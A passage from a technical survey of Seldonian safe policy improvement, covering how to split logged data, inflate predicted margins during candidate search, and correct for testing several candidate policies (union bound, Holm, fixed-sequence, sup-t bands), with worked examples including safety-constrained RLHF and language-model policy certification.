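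Estimating the behavior policy's probabilities, when the logs don't record them, can cause a similar problem. If the estimates come from the test data, each weight depends on the other test episodes, so the weighted costs are no longer independent. Estimating the probabilities on the selection data restores independence, but the estimates can still be wrong. If the behavior policy took an action with probability 0.1 and the estimate is 0.2, the weight is half what it should be, and so is the weighted cost.

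**Choosing among random splits.** A user who gets NSF may change the random seed and split again. With ten splits, the error rate can again be as high as 10δ, though it is usually lower because test sets drawn from the same logs overlap heavily. Assuming roughly normal averages, a single policy fixed in advance, with a true cost at the limit, has about a 15% chance of passing at least one of ten 20/80 splits. That is three times the stated rate, even without a search for a policy. To keep the stated rate, the user has to choose the seed in advance and accept the first result.

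**Retraining after a pass.** If a team reruns the search on all the logs after a candidate has passed, the resulting policy has no certificate, because it is a new policy and no unseen episodes are left to test it on. The team may still want to do this to use the four fifths of the logs left out of the candidate's training, and the new policy may well be better than the certified one.

Retraining is fine if it comes before the test. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which certifies when a model may answer and when it should abstain, splits its planning data into two parts, builds several options on one and chooses among them on the other. It then refits the model's score on all the planning data before using the certification data. A team certifying policies can likewise try out search methods on parts of the selection data, rerun the best one on all of it, and submit the resulting policy for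 certification.

Analysts can leak information from the test data into the choice of candidates. For example, an analyst who has seen a chart of outcomes for the full logs may drop a kind of policy because of it. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which deals with clinical decisions, guards against this by fixing the set of candidates before anyone inspects the safety outcomes.

### How many of the returned policies are bad

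Even with a perfect split, δ limits only how often a run returns a bad policy, counted over all runs, including those that return NSF. The share of bad policies among those returned can be much higher.

Suppose teams submit 1,000 candidates, each tested on its own data with δ = 0.05. Of these, 900 are over the limit and pass 5% of the time, and 100 are within the limit and pass 50% of the time. The tests then pass 45 bad policies and 50 good ones. The error rate per run is 45/1,000 = 4.5%, which satisfies the guarantee, but 45/95 = 47% of the policies that pass are bad.

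In general, if a share q of the candidates is bad, bad candidates pass with probability a and good ones with probability p, then

share of returned policies that are bad = q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·p)

With a = 0.05, this gives:

| Bad candidates | Good candidates pass 10% of the time | Good candidates pass 50% of the time | Good candidates pass 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 47% | 32% |
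| 50% | 33% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.6% |

So the share depends on the quality of the search and the amount of test data, neither of which affects the guarantee. The table's estimates are also pessimistic, because only candidates barely over the limit pass as often as 5% of the time. In the earlier example with a limit of 0.50, a policy with a cost of 0.52 passed about 0.1% of the time. If all 900 bad candidates passed at that rate, about 2% of the returned policies would be bad.

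A stricter δ also rejects more good policies, which limits how much it helps. If the averages are roughly normal, a policy that passes half the time at δ = 0.05 passes about a quarter of the time at δ = 0.01. In the example, making δ five times smaller therefore lowers the share of bad policies among those that pass only from 47% to about 27%.

Someone who runs the algorithm once may care most about the guarantee per run. A hospital network or a regulator that sees only the policies that passed will care more about what share of them are bad. The usual experiments provide little information about that share. The Seldonian Toolkit's example plots how often its algorithm returns a policy separately from how often it returns one that breaks the constraint, over 100 trials. The algorithm began returning policies with about 15 days of data, needed about 1,000 days to return one every time, and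 never returned a bad one. Zero errors in 100 trials puts the error rate per run below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But if only 10 of the 100 trials had returned a policy, zero errors would still be compatible with 26% of returned policies being bad.

### 20/80, 40/60 and other splits

The 2015 paper puts 20% of the episodes in the selection data. UMass Amherst's tutorial puts 40% there, calls this "an arbitrary choice" and says the best way to divide the data is an open question.

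Take the running example of 5,000 episodes, with a standard deviation of 1, a limit of 0.50 and δ = 0.05:

| Selection/test split | Standard error of one policy's estimate in the search | Margin in the safety test | Highest average that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20/80 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.474 |
| 40/60 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.470 |

Raising the share of data used for selection from 20% to 40% makes the safety test only slightly harder and reduces the noise in the search by about 30%. This favors a 40/60 split when a normal approximation is good enough. A concentration inequality gives far wider margins, so the test needs more of the data, which may be why Thomas and colleagues kept the selection set small.

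The two splits also come from different problems. The tutorial's example is a regression, in which every prediction can be scored directly, while the 2015 paper had to weight each return, which produced a much longer tail. Other splits vary even more. The Seldonian Toolkit's example divides its data equally, whereas one experiment by Chittepu and colleagues used 72,000 samples for training and reserved 4,000, about 5% of the total, for the safety test. Such a small share was workable because the model being tested generates its own responses to the test prompts. The test therefore needs no importance weights, and 4,000 unweighted scores can give a fairly narrow margin.

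## Choosing a candidate that is likely to pass

When the candidate is tested on separate data, a poor search does not raise the error rate above δ. The search still affects how often a candidate passes and how much reward it earns.

According to the UMass tutorial, the candidate with the highest estimated reward often fails. If reward and cost rise together, the policy with the highest reward is likely to exceed the cost limit. The tutorial's regression problem, set out in UMass Amherst's *Coding Environment Setup*, is an extreme case. The outcome is the input plus standard normal noise, and the goal is to minimize the mean squared error, but one constraint requires that error to be at least 1.25. The best-fitting line has an error of about 1, so it should fail however much data there is.

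A policy whose true cost is within the limit can still fail the test. In the running example, with a limit of 0.50 and 4,000 test episodes, a candidate needs an average weighted cost of at most 0.474 to pass. A policy with a true cost of 0.48 passes about 35% of the time, and one with a true cost of 0.45 passes about 94% of the time. Unless the policy at 0.48 earns far more reward, the one at 0.45 is the better candidate.

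### The two-part objective

Thomas and colleagues build a forecast of the safety test into the search. Restated for costs, their algorithm gives each policy a score:

- if the predicted upper cost bound is at or below the limit, the score is the policy's estimated reward;
- otherwise, the score is minus the predicted bound, so a lower bound scores better.

The second rule guides the optimizer's search when every policy it has tried looks likely to fail. If it never finds one that looks likely to pass, it submits the policy with the lowest predicted bound, which may still pass.

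In the 2015 paper, the objective and the constraint both concern the return, so the two kinds of score are on the same scale. With separate rewards and costs, a policy predicted to fail could outscore one predicted to pass. UMass Amherst's tutorial *Candidate Selection* prevents this by giving a policy predicted to fail a score of −100,000 minus the amount by which its predicted bounds exceed their limits. This penalty also makes it possible to use Powell's method, an optimizer that can't handle constraints directly.

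The predicted bound takes its mean and standard deviation from the selection data and its sample size from the test data. For Student's t, with n selection episodes and m test episodes, the 2015 formula becomes

predicted bound = x̄ + t · s / √m

where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n weighted costs in the selection data, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The other bounds work similarly. The bootstrap version, for example, draws m values at a time from the selection data instead of n.

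Using n in place of m would predict the margin for a test on the selection episodes instead of the test episodes. With n = 1,000 selection episodes and m = 4,000 test episodes, the safety test's margin is 0.026, but a formula with n would give 0.052.

### How far to widen the predicted margin

Thomas and colleagues report that this search overfits when there are few episodes. It finds a policy that it predicts will perform exceptionally well and pass easily, and the policy then fails. The UMass tutorial describes the same overconfidence when the objective conflicts with the constraint. It deals with this by doubling the margin in the prediction, which it calls "a hack":

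predicted bound = x̄ + 2 · t · s / √m

The safety test keeps the ordinary margin, so inflating the prediction has no effect on the guarantee.

Later Seldonian work has no standard multiplier. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) describes software that also separates candidate selection from the safety test, but it doesn't mention an inflation factor. Chittepu and colleagues use a two-term formula with factors of 4 and 2, which they say worked well empirically.

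None of these sources derives its factor, but a rough calculation is possible if the averages are close to normally distributed. Suppose the search multiplies the margin by k and selects a policy that only just meets the inflated prediction. With a cost limit L, the policy's average on the selection data is L − k·z_δ·s/√m, where z_δ is the normal quantile for δ (1.645 for δ = 0.05). The safety test requires an average of at most L − z_δ·s/√m on the test data. The policy therefore passes if its average is no more than (k − 1)·z_δ·s/√m higher on the test data than on the selection data.

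For a policy that the search did not pick for its low estimate, the difference between the two averages has mean zero and standard deviation

s · √(1/n + 1/m) = (s/√m) · √(1 + m/n)

The chance of passing is then Φ((k − 1)·z_δ / √(1 + m/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to 1 − β and solving for k gives

k = 1 + (z_β / z_δ) · √(1 + m/n)

For an 80% chance of passing at δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 2.1 with a 20/80 split and 1.8 with a 40/60 split. The smaller the selection set, the noisier the forecast and the larger the multiplier has to be. In the running example, the options look like this:

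| Multiplier | Highest selection average allowed, 20/80 | Chance of passing, 20/80 | Highest selection average allowed, 40/60 | Chance of passing, 40/60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.474 | 50% | 0.470 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.461 | 64% | 0.455 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.448 | 77% | 0.440 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.422 | 93% | 0.410 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.396 | 99% | 0.380 | over 99% |

Without inflation, a candidate that is only just predicted to pass has about a 50% chance of passing, even before any selection bias. The tutorial's inflation factor of 2 is sensible for its own problem. With its 40/60 split and δ = 0.1, the formula gives such a candidate a 79% chance of passing.

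Doubling the margin makes the objective worse. The tutorial's program returns a line with intercept 0.584 and slope 1.056, which has a true mean squared error of about 1.345. The constraint only requires an error of at least 1.25. The doubled margin, about 0.086, accounts for nearly all of the gap. With the ordinary margin, the error could have been about 0.04 lower, but the chance of passing would have been about 50%.

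The best amount of inflation depends on how much reward there is to gain. Suppose that each unit of extra cost over the old policy brings one unit of extra reward, and that the search always chooses a candidate that is only just predicted to pass. With a 20/80 split and an old policy with a cost of 0.40, the expected gain (the chance of passing times the gain) is highest with a multiplier of about 1.5. It is about half as large with a multiplier of 3, and a multiplier of 4 leaves no room for improvement. If the old policy has a cost of 0.20, the best multiplier is about 3, because a better chance of passing then adds much more to the expected gain than the last few hundredths of reward would.

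These figures ignore the winner's curse, which can be larger than everything else in the calculation. In the earlier example with 100 independent candidates, the lowest estimate was about 2.5 standard errors too low. With 1,000 selection episodes, that is 0.079, or three times the safety test's margin. The search would need a multiplier of about 4 to give its candidate even a 50% chance of passing. The bias is smaller when the candidates are similar, but the formula doesn't give its size.

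Inflation also doesn't prevent the worst kind of overfitting. In the clinic example, the overfitted policy's weighted costs had a standard deviation of 0, so doubling it has no effect. A search that can find such a policy needs limits on which policies it may consider.

### Keeping the candidate close to the old policy

Thomas and colleagues limit the search to mixtures of a new policy π and the initial policy π₀:

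μ(a | s) = α · π(a | s) + (1 − α) · π₀(a | s)

The search can return any π, but α limits how far the mixture can move from the initial policy. If α = 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

When the initial policy also produced the logs, each step's ratio in the importance weight is at least 1 − α, so the search can no longer give a high-cost episode zero weight in the estimate. In the clinic example with α = 0.5, avoiding all the failed treatments lowers the estimated cost from 0.60 to 0.30 instead of to 0. That is still a large error. The protection is also weaker for longer episodes because the ratios multiply. Over 20 steps with α = 0.5, a weight can be as low as about one in a million.

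A small α prevents overfitting but also rules out policies that differ much from the old one, including many good ones. Thomas and colleagues choose it by cross-validation within the selection data:

1. Divide the selection data into k folds, where k is 20 or half the number of episodes, whichever is smaller. (This k has nothing to do with the multiplier.)
2. For a given α, search for the best mixture on all folds but one, and compute its two-part score on the fold left out. The predicted bound still uses the size of the test data.
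3. Repeat for every fold and average the scores.
4. Take the α with the highest average, and search again with it on all the selection data.

In the clinic example, testing the policy on the left-out patients would reveal the problem. The policy does no better than chance on them, so its estimated cost for them is about 0.60 for every α.

With the concentration inequality, this cross-validation cut the data needed for a first improvement on the mountain car problem from 900 episodes to 400. The search uses only 80 of those 400 episodes, so a better search evidently matters a lot at that size. Cross-validation takes more computing time, since every value of α needs a separate search for each fold. When Thomas and colleagues ran the algorithm repeatedly on a growing data set, they used cross-validation only until the first improvement. Using it for longer brought little benefit.

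The small folds may be a weakness. Splitting 80 episodes into 20 folds leaves four in each, and the paper estimates the return with the self-normalized estimator. On a single episode with a positive weight, the weight cancels, so the estimate is the episode's logged return regardless of the policy being evaluated. On four episodes, the estimate can still depend more on the logs than on the policy. The predicted bound uses ordinary importance weights, so it doesn't have this problem.

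### Choosing training settings with repeated splits

Besides α, most users must choose among several learning algorithms and their settings, such as learning rate or network size, and this choice can matter as much as the data. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022) argue in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* that a single split into training and validation data is too unreliable for making it. If high-reward episodes are rare, the training set may contain none for the algorithm to learn from, or the validation set may contain none to show that it has learned anything. They construct a problem in which choosing by a single split has a substantial probability of selecting the wrong algorithm, while averaging over enough splits selects the right one.

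Their procedure randomly splits the data in half, trains every combination of algorithm and settings on one half, and scores the resulting policies on the other. It repeats this several times, picks the combination with the best average score, and uses it to train a final policy on all the data. The validation sets from different repeats can overlap, so they stay large no matter how many repeats there are, whereas in ordinary cross-validation they shrink as the number of folds grows.

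The researchers tested this on eight data sets, with up to 540 combinations to choose from. These are the true average returns of the final policies on four of them:

| Task | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment, 200 patients | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Sepsis treatment with partial information, 1,000 patients | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
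| Robot transport task, 200 demonstrations | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Simulated hopping robot, random data | 325.37 | 324.92 | 325.37 | 325.37 |

Five random splits matched or beat the alternatives on all eight data sets, though on some the difference was negligible. In the sepsis task with partial information, their advantage over a single split shrank as the data grew from 200 patients to 5,000. Five-fold cross-validation did poorly on the sepsis tasks, which suggests that the 20 folds used in the 2015 paper may not be the best choice.

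Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't accurately estimate the final policy's value, because of the final retraining. Someone who needs a certificate can run the whole procedure on the selection data alone. With 1,000 patients and a 20/80 split, the selection data would hold 200 patients, the size at which repeated splits helped most. It would also make sense to average the two-part score, instead of the estimated return, over the splits, so that the procedure favors settings that lead to policies likely to pass.

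### Weighing the chance of passing against the gain

The two-part score treats the forecast as a yes or a no. A policy whose predicted bound is a hair below the limit gets full credit for its reward, while one a hair above gets none. Cho and colleagues replace this with an estimated probability of passing. Their method, CSPI (calibrated safe policy improvement), chooses among threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score on some scale reaches a cutoff. It tests whether a new cutoff is better than the current one. For each cutoff, it estimates the gain over the current policy and computes

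estimated chance of passing = Φ(estimated gain / (s/√m) − z_δ)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the individual contributions to the estimated gain. CSPI then submits the cutoff with the largest product of estimated gain and chance of passing. This can select a cutoff with a somewhat lower chance of passing but a much larger estimated gain, so the user doesn't have to pick a multiplier.

For a cost certificate, the formula uses the limit minus the estimated cost in place of the gain. The search then multiplies the result by the estimated gain in reward.

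The formula treats the estimate from the n selection episodes as the true value, so it accounts for noise only in the m test episodes. In the running example with a 20/80 split, it gives a policy with an estimated cost of 0.448 a 95% chance of passing. The earlier calculation, which includes both sources of noise, gives 77%. Dividing the whole expression inside Φ by √(1 + m/n) would account for the selection noise, but not for the bias from picking the best of many estimates.

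The omission may not make the choice much worse. In the example with an old policy at 0.20, the uncorrected formula leads to a candidate whose expected gain is only about 4% below the best possible. But the user would expect that candidate to pass 98% of the time, when the true figure is about 81%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that passing probabilities from a small selection set are too optimistic, and they address this by submitting several candidates instead of correcting the formula.

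### A language model trained to pass the test

Chittepu and colleagues applied inflation to a much larger search in HC-RLHF (high-confidence safe reinforcement learning from human feedback). Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on scores from another model, which was trained to predict human preferences. HC-RLHF uses two such models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. Each learns from pairs of responses in which a person marked the more helpful or more harmful one.

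The training step looks for the language model with the highest average reward, less a penalty for drifting from the starting model, subject to

average cost + K · s ≤ τ

where τ is the cost limit and s is the standard deviation of the costs. The inflated margin is

K = 4 · t_B / √B + 2 · t_m / √m

Here B is the number of samples in one training step, m is the number of test prompts, and t_B and t_m are the matching Student's t quantiles. The first term allows for the noise in each training step, and the second is the tutorial's doubled margin. During training, a multiplier on the constraint rises while the model violates the constraint and falls while the model more than satisfies it. The program tracks the average and standard deviation of the cost over the latest 256 responses on each of four processors.

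The finished model then goes through the usual safety test, which uses the ordinary t bound. As printed, the algorithm compares the bound with 0 instead of τ, which is correct only when τ = 0.

The inflation is much larger than a doubling. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 test prompts and 128 responses per training step (32 on each processor), K is about 0.5, while the safety test's margin is about 0.02 standard deviations. The margin in the training constraint is therefore about 24 times the margin in the test. This may well be why all 30 candidates passed in the trials at τ = 0. Those trials used a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, and drew training sets of 1,000 by resampling.

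In a second experiment, the researchers used HC-RLHF to train Llama3.2-3B once at each of five limits. They compared the results with those of Safe RLHF, an earlier method that constrains the average cost but has no margin or safety test. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met those of −9 and −12. We would expect this if the margin helps when the limit is hard to meet, but the researchers acknowledge that one run per limit is weak evidence.

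Extra caution would normally cost some helpfulness, yet the HC-RLHF models also came out as more helpful. When both methods gave safe answers, the reward model preferred HC-RLHF's answer 70% of the time for Llama3.2-3B and 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B. Since HC-RLHF trains on that same reward model, these figures may partly reflect better optimization rather than better answers. The researchers also had a GPT-4 model compare answers to 100 new prompts:

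| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The lead in helpfulness is clear for both models. The lead in harmlessness is less certain, because two equally harmless models would produce gaps at least this large about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. The paper doesn't report results for other values of the two factors, so we can't tell how much the inflation reduced helpfulness, or whether a smaller margin would have passed just as often.

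The cost limit is also a problem, because comparisons between pairs of answers determine only the differences between their scores. Adding a constant to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but move the average relative to the limit. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the cost model's scores up for harmful answers and down for harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out, so nothing in their cost model's training objective makes 0 the boundary between harmless and harmful. A certificate that the average cost is below 0 is valid only with respect to that model's scores.

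## Testing several candidates at once

If the search selects only one candidate and that candidate fails the test, the result is NSF, even if the runner-up would have passed. The user can't test the runner-up afterwards, but can decide in advance to test several candidates and divide δ among the tests.

Suppose the search hands over K candidates before anyone looks at the test data. The user computes an upper cost bound for each at error level δ/K, and may return any candidate whose bound is at or below the limit. The proof extends the one for a single candidate:

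1. Once the selection data are known, the list consists of K definite policies, so the earlier proof applies to each. A candidate over the limit passes with probability at most δ/K.
2. If B of the K candidates are over the limit, the union bound gives a probability of at most B · δ/K ≤ δ that any of them passes.
3. If none of them passes, every candidate that did pass is within the limit, so the user can return any one of them.

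The user can choose among the candidates that passed by any rule, including one that reuses the test data, such as picking the candidate with the highest estimated reward on all the logs. The proof holds however strongly the candidates' estimates are correlated. It requires a finite list of candidates because δ/K shrinks to zero as K grows, so a continuous class of policies requires a different method.

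In the running example, with a limit of 0.50 and 4,000 test episodes, a single candidate needs an average weighted cost of at most 0.474 to pass. This maximum falls to 0.469 with two candidates, 0.459 with ten, and 0.448 with 100.

A second candidate is useful when the selection data don't reliably show which policy is better. If two policies have true costs of 0.44 and 0.49 and their estimates are independent, a search with 1,000 selection episodes ranks them correctly about 87% of the time. Submitting only the apparent winner then leads to a new policy in 87.5% of runs, while submitting both, each at δ/2, does so in 97%. If the two candidates are nearly identical, though, the second only makes the test stricter. A policy with a true cost of 0.46 passes 81% of the time alone and 72% of the time when it shares δ with a near copy.

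The shares of δ can be unequal, as long as the user sets them beforehand and they add up to δ. Giving 0.04 to the favorite and 0.01 to a backup lowers the favorite's maximum passing average only from 0.474 to 0.472, and the backup can still pass with an average of 0.463 or below.

### When the limit is the old policy's own cost

So far, the limit has been a known number. If a new policy must instead cost no more than the old one, the old policy's cost has to be estimated too, and that estimate can also be wrong. Thomas and colleagues handle this in their 2017 preprint by counting the old policy as one more test. For l candidates, their algorithm computes l + 1 bounds, each at error level δ/(l + 1). In terms of costs, these are a lower bound for the old policy and an upper bound for each candidate. A candidate passes if its upper bound is at or below the old policy's lower bound. With probability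 at least 1 − δ, all the bounds hold, and then no candidate that passes costs more than the old policy.

Thomas and colleagues used this algorithm in their diabetes experiment. The insulin formula has two adjustable parameters, and a doctor sets a range for each. The algorithm considered 27 smaller ranges, each covering a quarter of the doctor's. An automatic tiling scheme produced them without using the logs, so the algorithm could test all 27 without splitting the data. Each bound had an error level of 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, which raises the normal quantile from 1.645 to about 2.91. Even so, the algorithm sometimes returned a new policy with only a month of data. They recommend this approach mainly for users who have a few ideas for improving the old policy.

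Bounding the two policies separately wastes data if they usually act alike. Cho and colleagues estimate the difference in their costs directly. Two of their threshold policies differ only for people with scores between the two cutoffs, so everybody else contributes zero to the difference. Suppose each policy's weighted costs have a standard deviation of 1 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. With one candidate and 4,000 test episodes, two separate bounds at 0.025 require an estimated improvement of 0.062, while a single test of the difference at 0.05 requires 0.013.

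### Several limits on one policy

Many users have more than one limit, such as one on low blood sugar and another on high blood sugar. Testing one candidate against several limits doesn't require the correction needed for testing several candidates, as long as the procedure returns the candidate only when it passes every test.

Testing each limit at the full δ keeps the probability of returning a policy that breaks any limit at or below δ. Suppose the candidate breaks the limit on low blood sugar. It can be returned only if it wrongly passes the test for that limit, which has probability at most δ. The other test can only block the candidate, so it can't raise this probability. The same argument works if the candidate breaks the other limit, or both. Statisticians call this the intersection-union argument.

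Two separate Seldonian guarantees at 0.05 would allow a 10% error rate. When a single candidate must pass both tests, the error rate is at most 5%, even if each test uses the full 0.05.

With several candidates, the chance of a wrong pass can reach 10%. If one candidate breaks the first limit, another breaks the second, and every test uses the full 0.05, either candidate might wrongly pass. The correction is therefore for the number of candidates, not the number of tests.

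Take ten candidates and two limits, which makes 20 tests. For each bad candidate, name one limit that it breaks. That candidate can pass only if the named test errs, so at most ten tests matter and each can use 0.05/10 = 0.005. Dividing by 20 would be valid but stricter than necessary. With both limits at 0.50, the highest passing average is 0.459 at 0.005 and 0.456 at 0.0025. A candidate with a true cost of 0.45 on both measures, and independent estimates, passes both tests 52% of the time with the correct division and 41% of the time with the stricter one. (If both limits are the old policy's own costs, the two bounds for the old policy bring the divisor to 12.)

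Reporting bounds is different from checking limits. If a team wants to publish upper bounds on both kinds of cost for its candidate and claim that both are correct, it has to use δ/2 for each, because either bound could be wrong.

Thomas and colleagues split δ where the intersection-union argument makes it unnecessary. Their regression algorithm predicts students' grades and must keep the difference between the average errors for men and women between −ε and ε. It tests each end of this range at δ/2. But the true difference can't lie beyond both ends at once, so testing each end at the full δ would give the same guarantee with a narrower margin. A two-sided confidence interval on the difference itself would need the split.

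### Holm's step-down

The union bound covers the worst case, in which all K candidates are bad. Sture Holm's 1979 method relaxes the test as candidates pass. A candidate's p-value is the smallest error level at which it would pass. Holm's method tests the candidate with the smallest p-value at δ/K, the next at δ/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure.

Here is an example with four candidates and δ = 0.05:

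| Candidate | Average weighted cost | p-value | Level with the union bound | Level with Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.458 | 0.0040 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| B | 0.465 | 0.0134 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.468 | 0.0215 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.492 | 0.306 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 |

The union bound passes only A, while Holm passes A, B and C.

To see why the error rate stays at or below δ, suppose B of the K candidates are bad, meaning over the limit. When Holm's procedure reaches the first bad one, it has passed at most K − B others, so the current level is at most δ/B. A bad candidate can therefore pass only if at least one of the B bad ones has a p-value of at most δ/B. By the union bound, this happens with probability at most B · δ/B = δ.

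Holm never passes fewer candidates than the union bound, and it makes no assumption about correlations. But it doesn't reduce the number of NSFs, because both methods test the strongest candidate at δ/K and return NSF if it fails. Holm's benefit is a wider choice of passing candidates. If C earns the most reward, a user of the plain union bound has to choose A instead.

*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) used Holm's method to choose among 24 language-model policies, which combined six open models with two system prompts and two sampling settings. Three other language models rated each response from 0 to 100. The response's score was the median rating minus a fifth of the gap between the highest and lowest ratings.

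A good average can hide rare, very bad answers, so Shihab and colleagues certify a *floor*, a number that should lie at or below the 10th percentile of a candidate's scores. The procedure has three steps:

1. On 4,000 prompts, take each candidate's 7.5th percentile as its proposed floor.
2. On 2,500 fresh prompts, count the scores below the floor, and use an exact binomial test of whether at least 10% of all scores fall below it.
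3. Apply Holm's method to the 24 p-values and select the candidate with the highest certified floor. Abstain if no floor passes or if the highest is below a preset minimum.

Every candidate answers the prompts itself, so the test needs no importance weights, and the binomial test is valid at any sample size.

In the worked example, a Llama model with a safety-aware prompt had the tenth-smallest p-value, 0.0029. That is above the union bound's level of 0.05/24 = 0.0021 but below Holm's tenth level, 0.05/15 = 0.0033. Its floor of 62.4 was the highest certified, so using Holm instead of the union bound changed which policy the team would deploy.

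Over 500 trials, Shihab and colleagues report these averages:

| Result | Union bound | Holm |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates certified per trial | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| Highest certified floor | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| True 10th percentile of the selected policy | 64.1 | 65.1 |
| Trials ending in abstention | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| Selected floors that were valid | 97.0% | 96.4% |

Whenever one method certifies nothing on a dataset, so does the other, so Holm must have abstained less because it more often certified a floor high enough to meet the preset minimum.

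These figures are hard to reconcile with the design. If the prompts are independent, the true share of scores below a proposed floor should be about 7.5%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. A floor would have to be off by about six standard errors to exceed the true 10th percentile, yet Holm selected such a floor in 3.6% of trials. By the same arithmetic, the union bound should certify about 21 of the 24 floors, not 7.4. Dependence among the prompts could make the random errors larger, but the certificate assumes the prompts are independent. Holm's advantage over the union bound is a mathematical fact, but the size of the gain in these trials is uncertain.

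The certificate also covers only the judges' score. Shihab and colleagues compared that score with the benchmarks' own failure labels and found a false-pass rate of 5.3%.

### Testing in a fixed order

Fixed-sequence testing allows each candidate to be tested at the full δ if the user orders the candidates before seeing the test data. The procedure tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. The user can return any candidate that passed.

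A candidate over the limit can pass only if the first such candidate on the list passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The probability that any candidate over the limit passes is therefore at most δ.

Fixed-sequence testing suits a family of policies that runs from cautious to ambitious. Suppose the old policy has an average cost of 0.40 and a new one 0.60. The candidates are ten mixtures that follow the new policy 10%, 20%, ..., 100% of the time. If each episode has one decision, the mixtures have average costs of 0.42, 0.44, 0.46, 0.48, ..., 0.60. For simplicity, assume that the estimates equal these true costs and that every standard deviation is 1. Fixed-sequence testing requires an estimate of at most 0.474, so it certifies the first three mixtures and stops at 0.48. The union bound over ten candidates requires at most 0.459, so it certifies only two. Holm's method certifies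 the third as well, whose p-value of 0.0057 is just below the required level of 0.05/8 = 0.00625.

The order of the candidates matters because the procedure has to stop at the first failure for the proof to hold. If the most ambitious mixture came first, it would fail and the output would be NSF, even though three others could have passed. The user can choose the order with the selection data, for instance by ranking candidates by their predicted chance of passing.

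*Available Guardrails* combines a fixed sequence with the union bound. A model answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold, and the certificate has to hold for each of J groups, such as types of request. Within each group, the procedure starts at a planned threshold and tests successively lower ones, which let the model answer more often. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. Each test uses δ/J, which corrects for the number of groups but not the number of thresholds. The paper credits the sequential scheme to Learn then Test, a 2021 framework by Angelopoulos and colleagues for choosing a model's settings with a guaranteed limit on its errors.

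### Using the correlations between candidates

The union bound and Holm allow for any correlation, so they are stricter than necessary when candidates resemble each other. A *sup-t band* estimates the correlations and sets the margin accordingly. For upper cost bounds, it works like this:

1. From the test data, estimate the standard deviation of each candidate's weighted costs and the correlations between candidates.
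2. Simulate thousands of sets of normal errors with those correlations, scaled to a standard deviation of 1.
3. In each set, keep the lowest error, which is the one that makes a candidate look cheapest.
4. Find the number c such that the lowest error is below −c in a share δ of the sets.
5. Give every candidate the bound x̄ + c · s/√m, where x̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of its weighted costs and m is the number of test episodes.

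For ten candidates, 4,000 test episodes and δ = 0.05, with the same correlation between every pair, the results are approximately:

| Correlation | Critical value c | Highest average that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.57 | 0.459 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 0.461 |
| 0.9 | 2.08 | 0.467 |
| 0.99 | 1.79 | 0.472 |

The union bound uses 2.58 in every row, and a test of a single candidate uses 1.645. A sup-t band is therefore barely tighter than the union bound if the candidates are unrelated, but almost as tight as a single-candidate bound if they are close variants of one policy. The band requires the averages to be jointly close to normal, which can fail when the importance weights have a long tail. Holm's method doesn't have this requirement, because it also works with exact p-values.

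Cho and colleagues use this band in CSPI-MT, the multiple-testing version of their method for choosing a cutoff. The printed algorithm has a sign error. It subtracts a critical value that is already negative, so implementing it as printed would raise the lower bounds on the gain instead of lowering them.

CSPI-MT puts 20% of the data in the selection set and 80% in the test set. It uses the selection data to build the list of cutoffs:

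1. Start with the cutoff that has the highest estimated chance of passing.
2. Keep as possible additions only the cutoffs with at least as large an estimated gain.
3. Consider these in order of their correlation with the starting cutoff, strongest first. They raise the critical value least.
4. Add a cutoff if the predicted lower bounds of all cutoffs on the enlarged list stay above zero.

This greedy search chooses one cutoff at a time and never revisits a choice. Finding the best possible list would require checking every combination, because the critical value depends on the whole list. After the safety test, CSPI-MT returns the passing cutoff with the largest estimated gain on all the data. The guarantee still holds when the test data are reused this way, but the estimated gain becomes biased.

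The researchers tried the method on synthetic data and on a French experiment with 33,797 job seekers. The experiment had randomly assigned people to publicly or privately run counseling and recorded whether they found work within six months. Here a policy sets a minimum age for the public program, and the existing policy gives everyone the private one. Each simulation drew 25,000 records from the data with replacement.

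At δ = 0.05, CSPI-MT passed more than twice as often as the t-test version of the 2015 algorithm on two synthetic problems, and 50% more often on the French data. But CSPI, which tests only one cutoff, also achieved those gains, so they did not require multiple testing.

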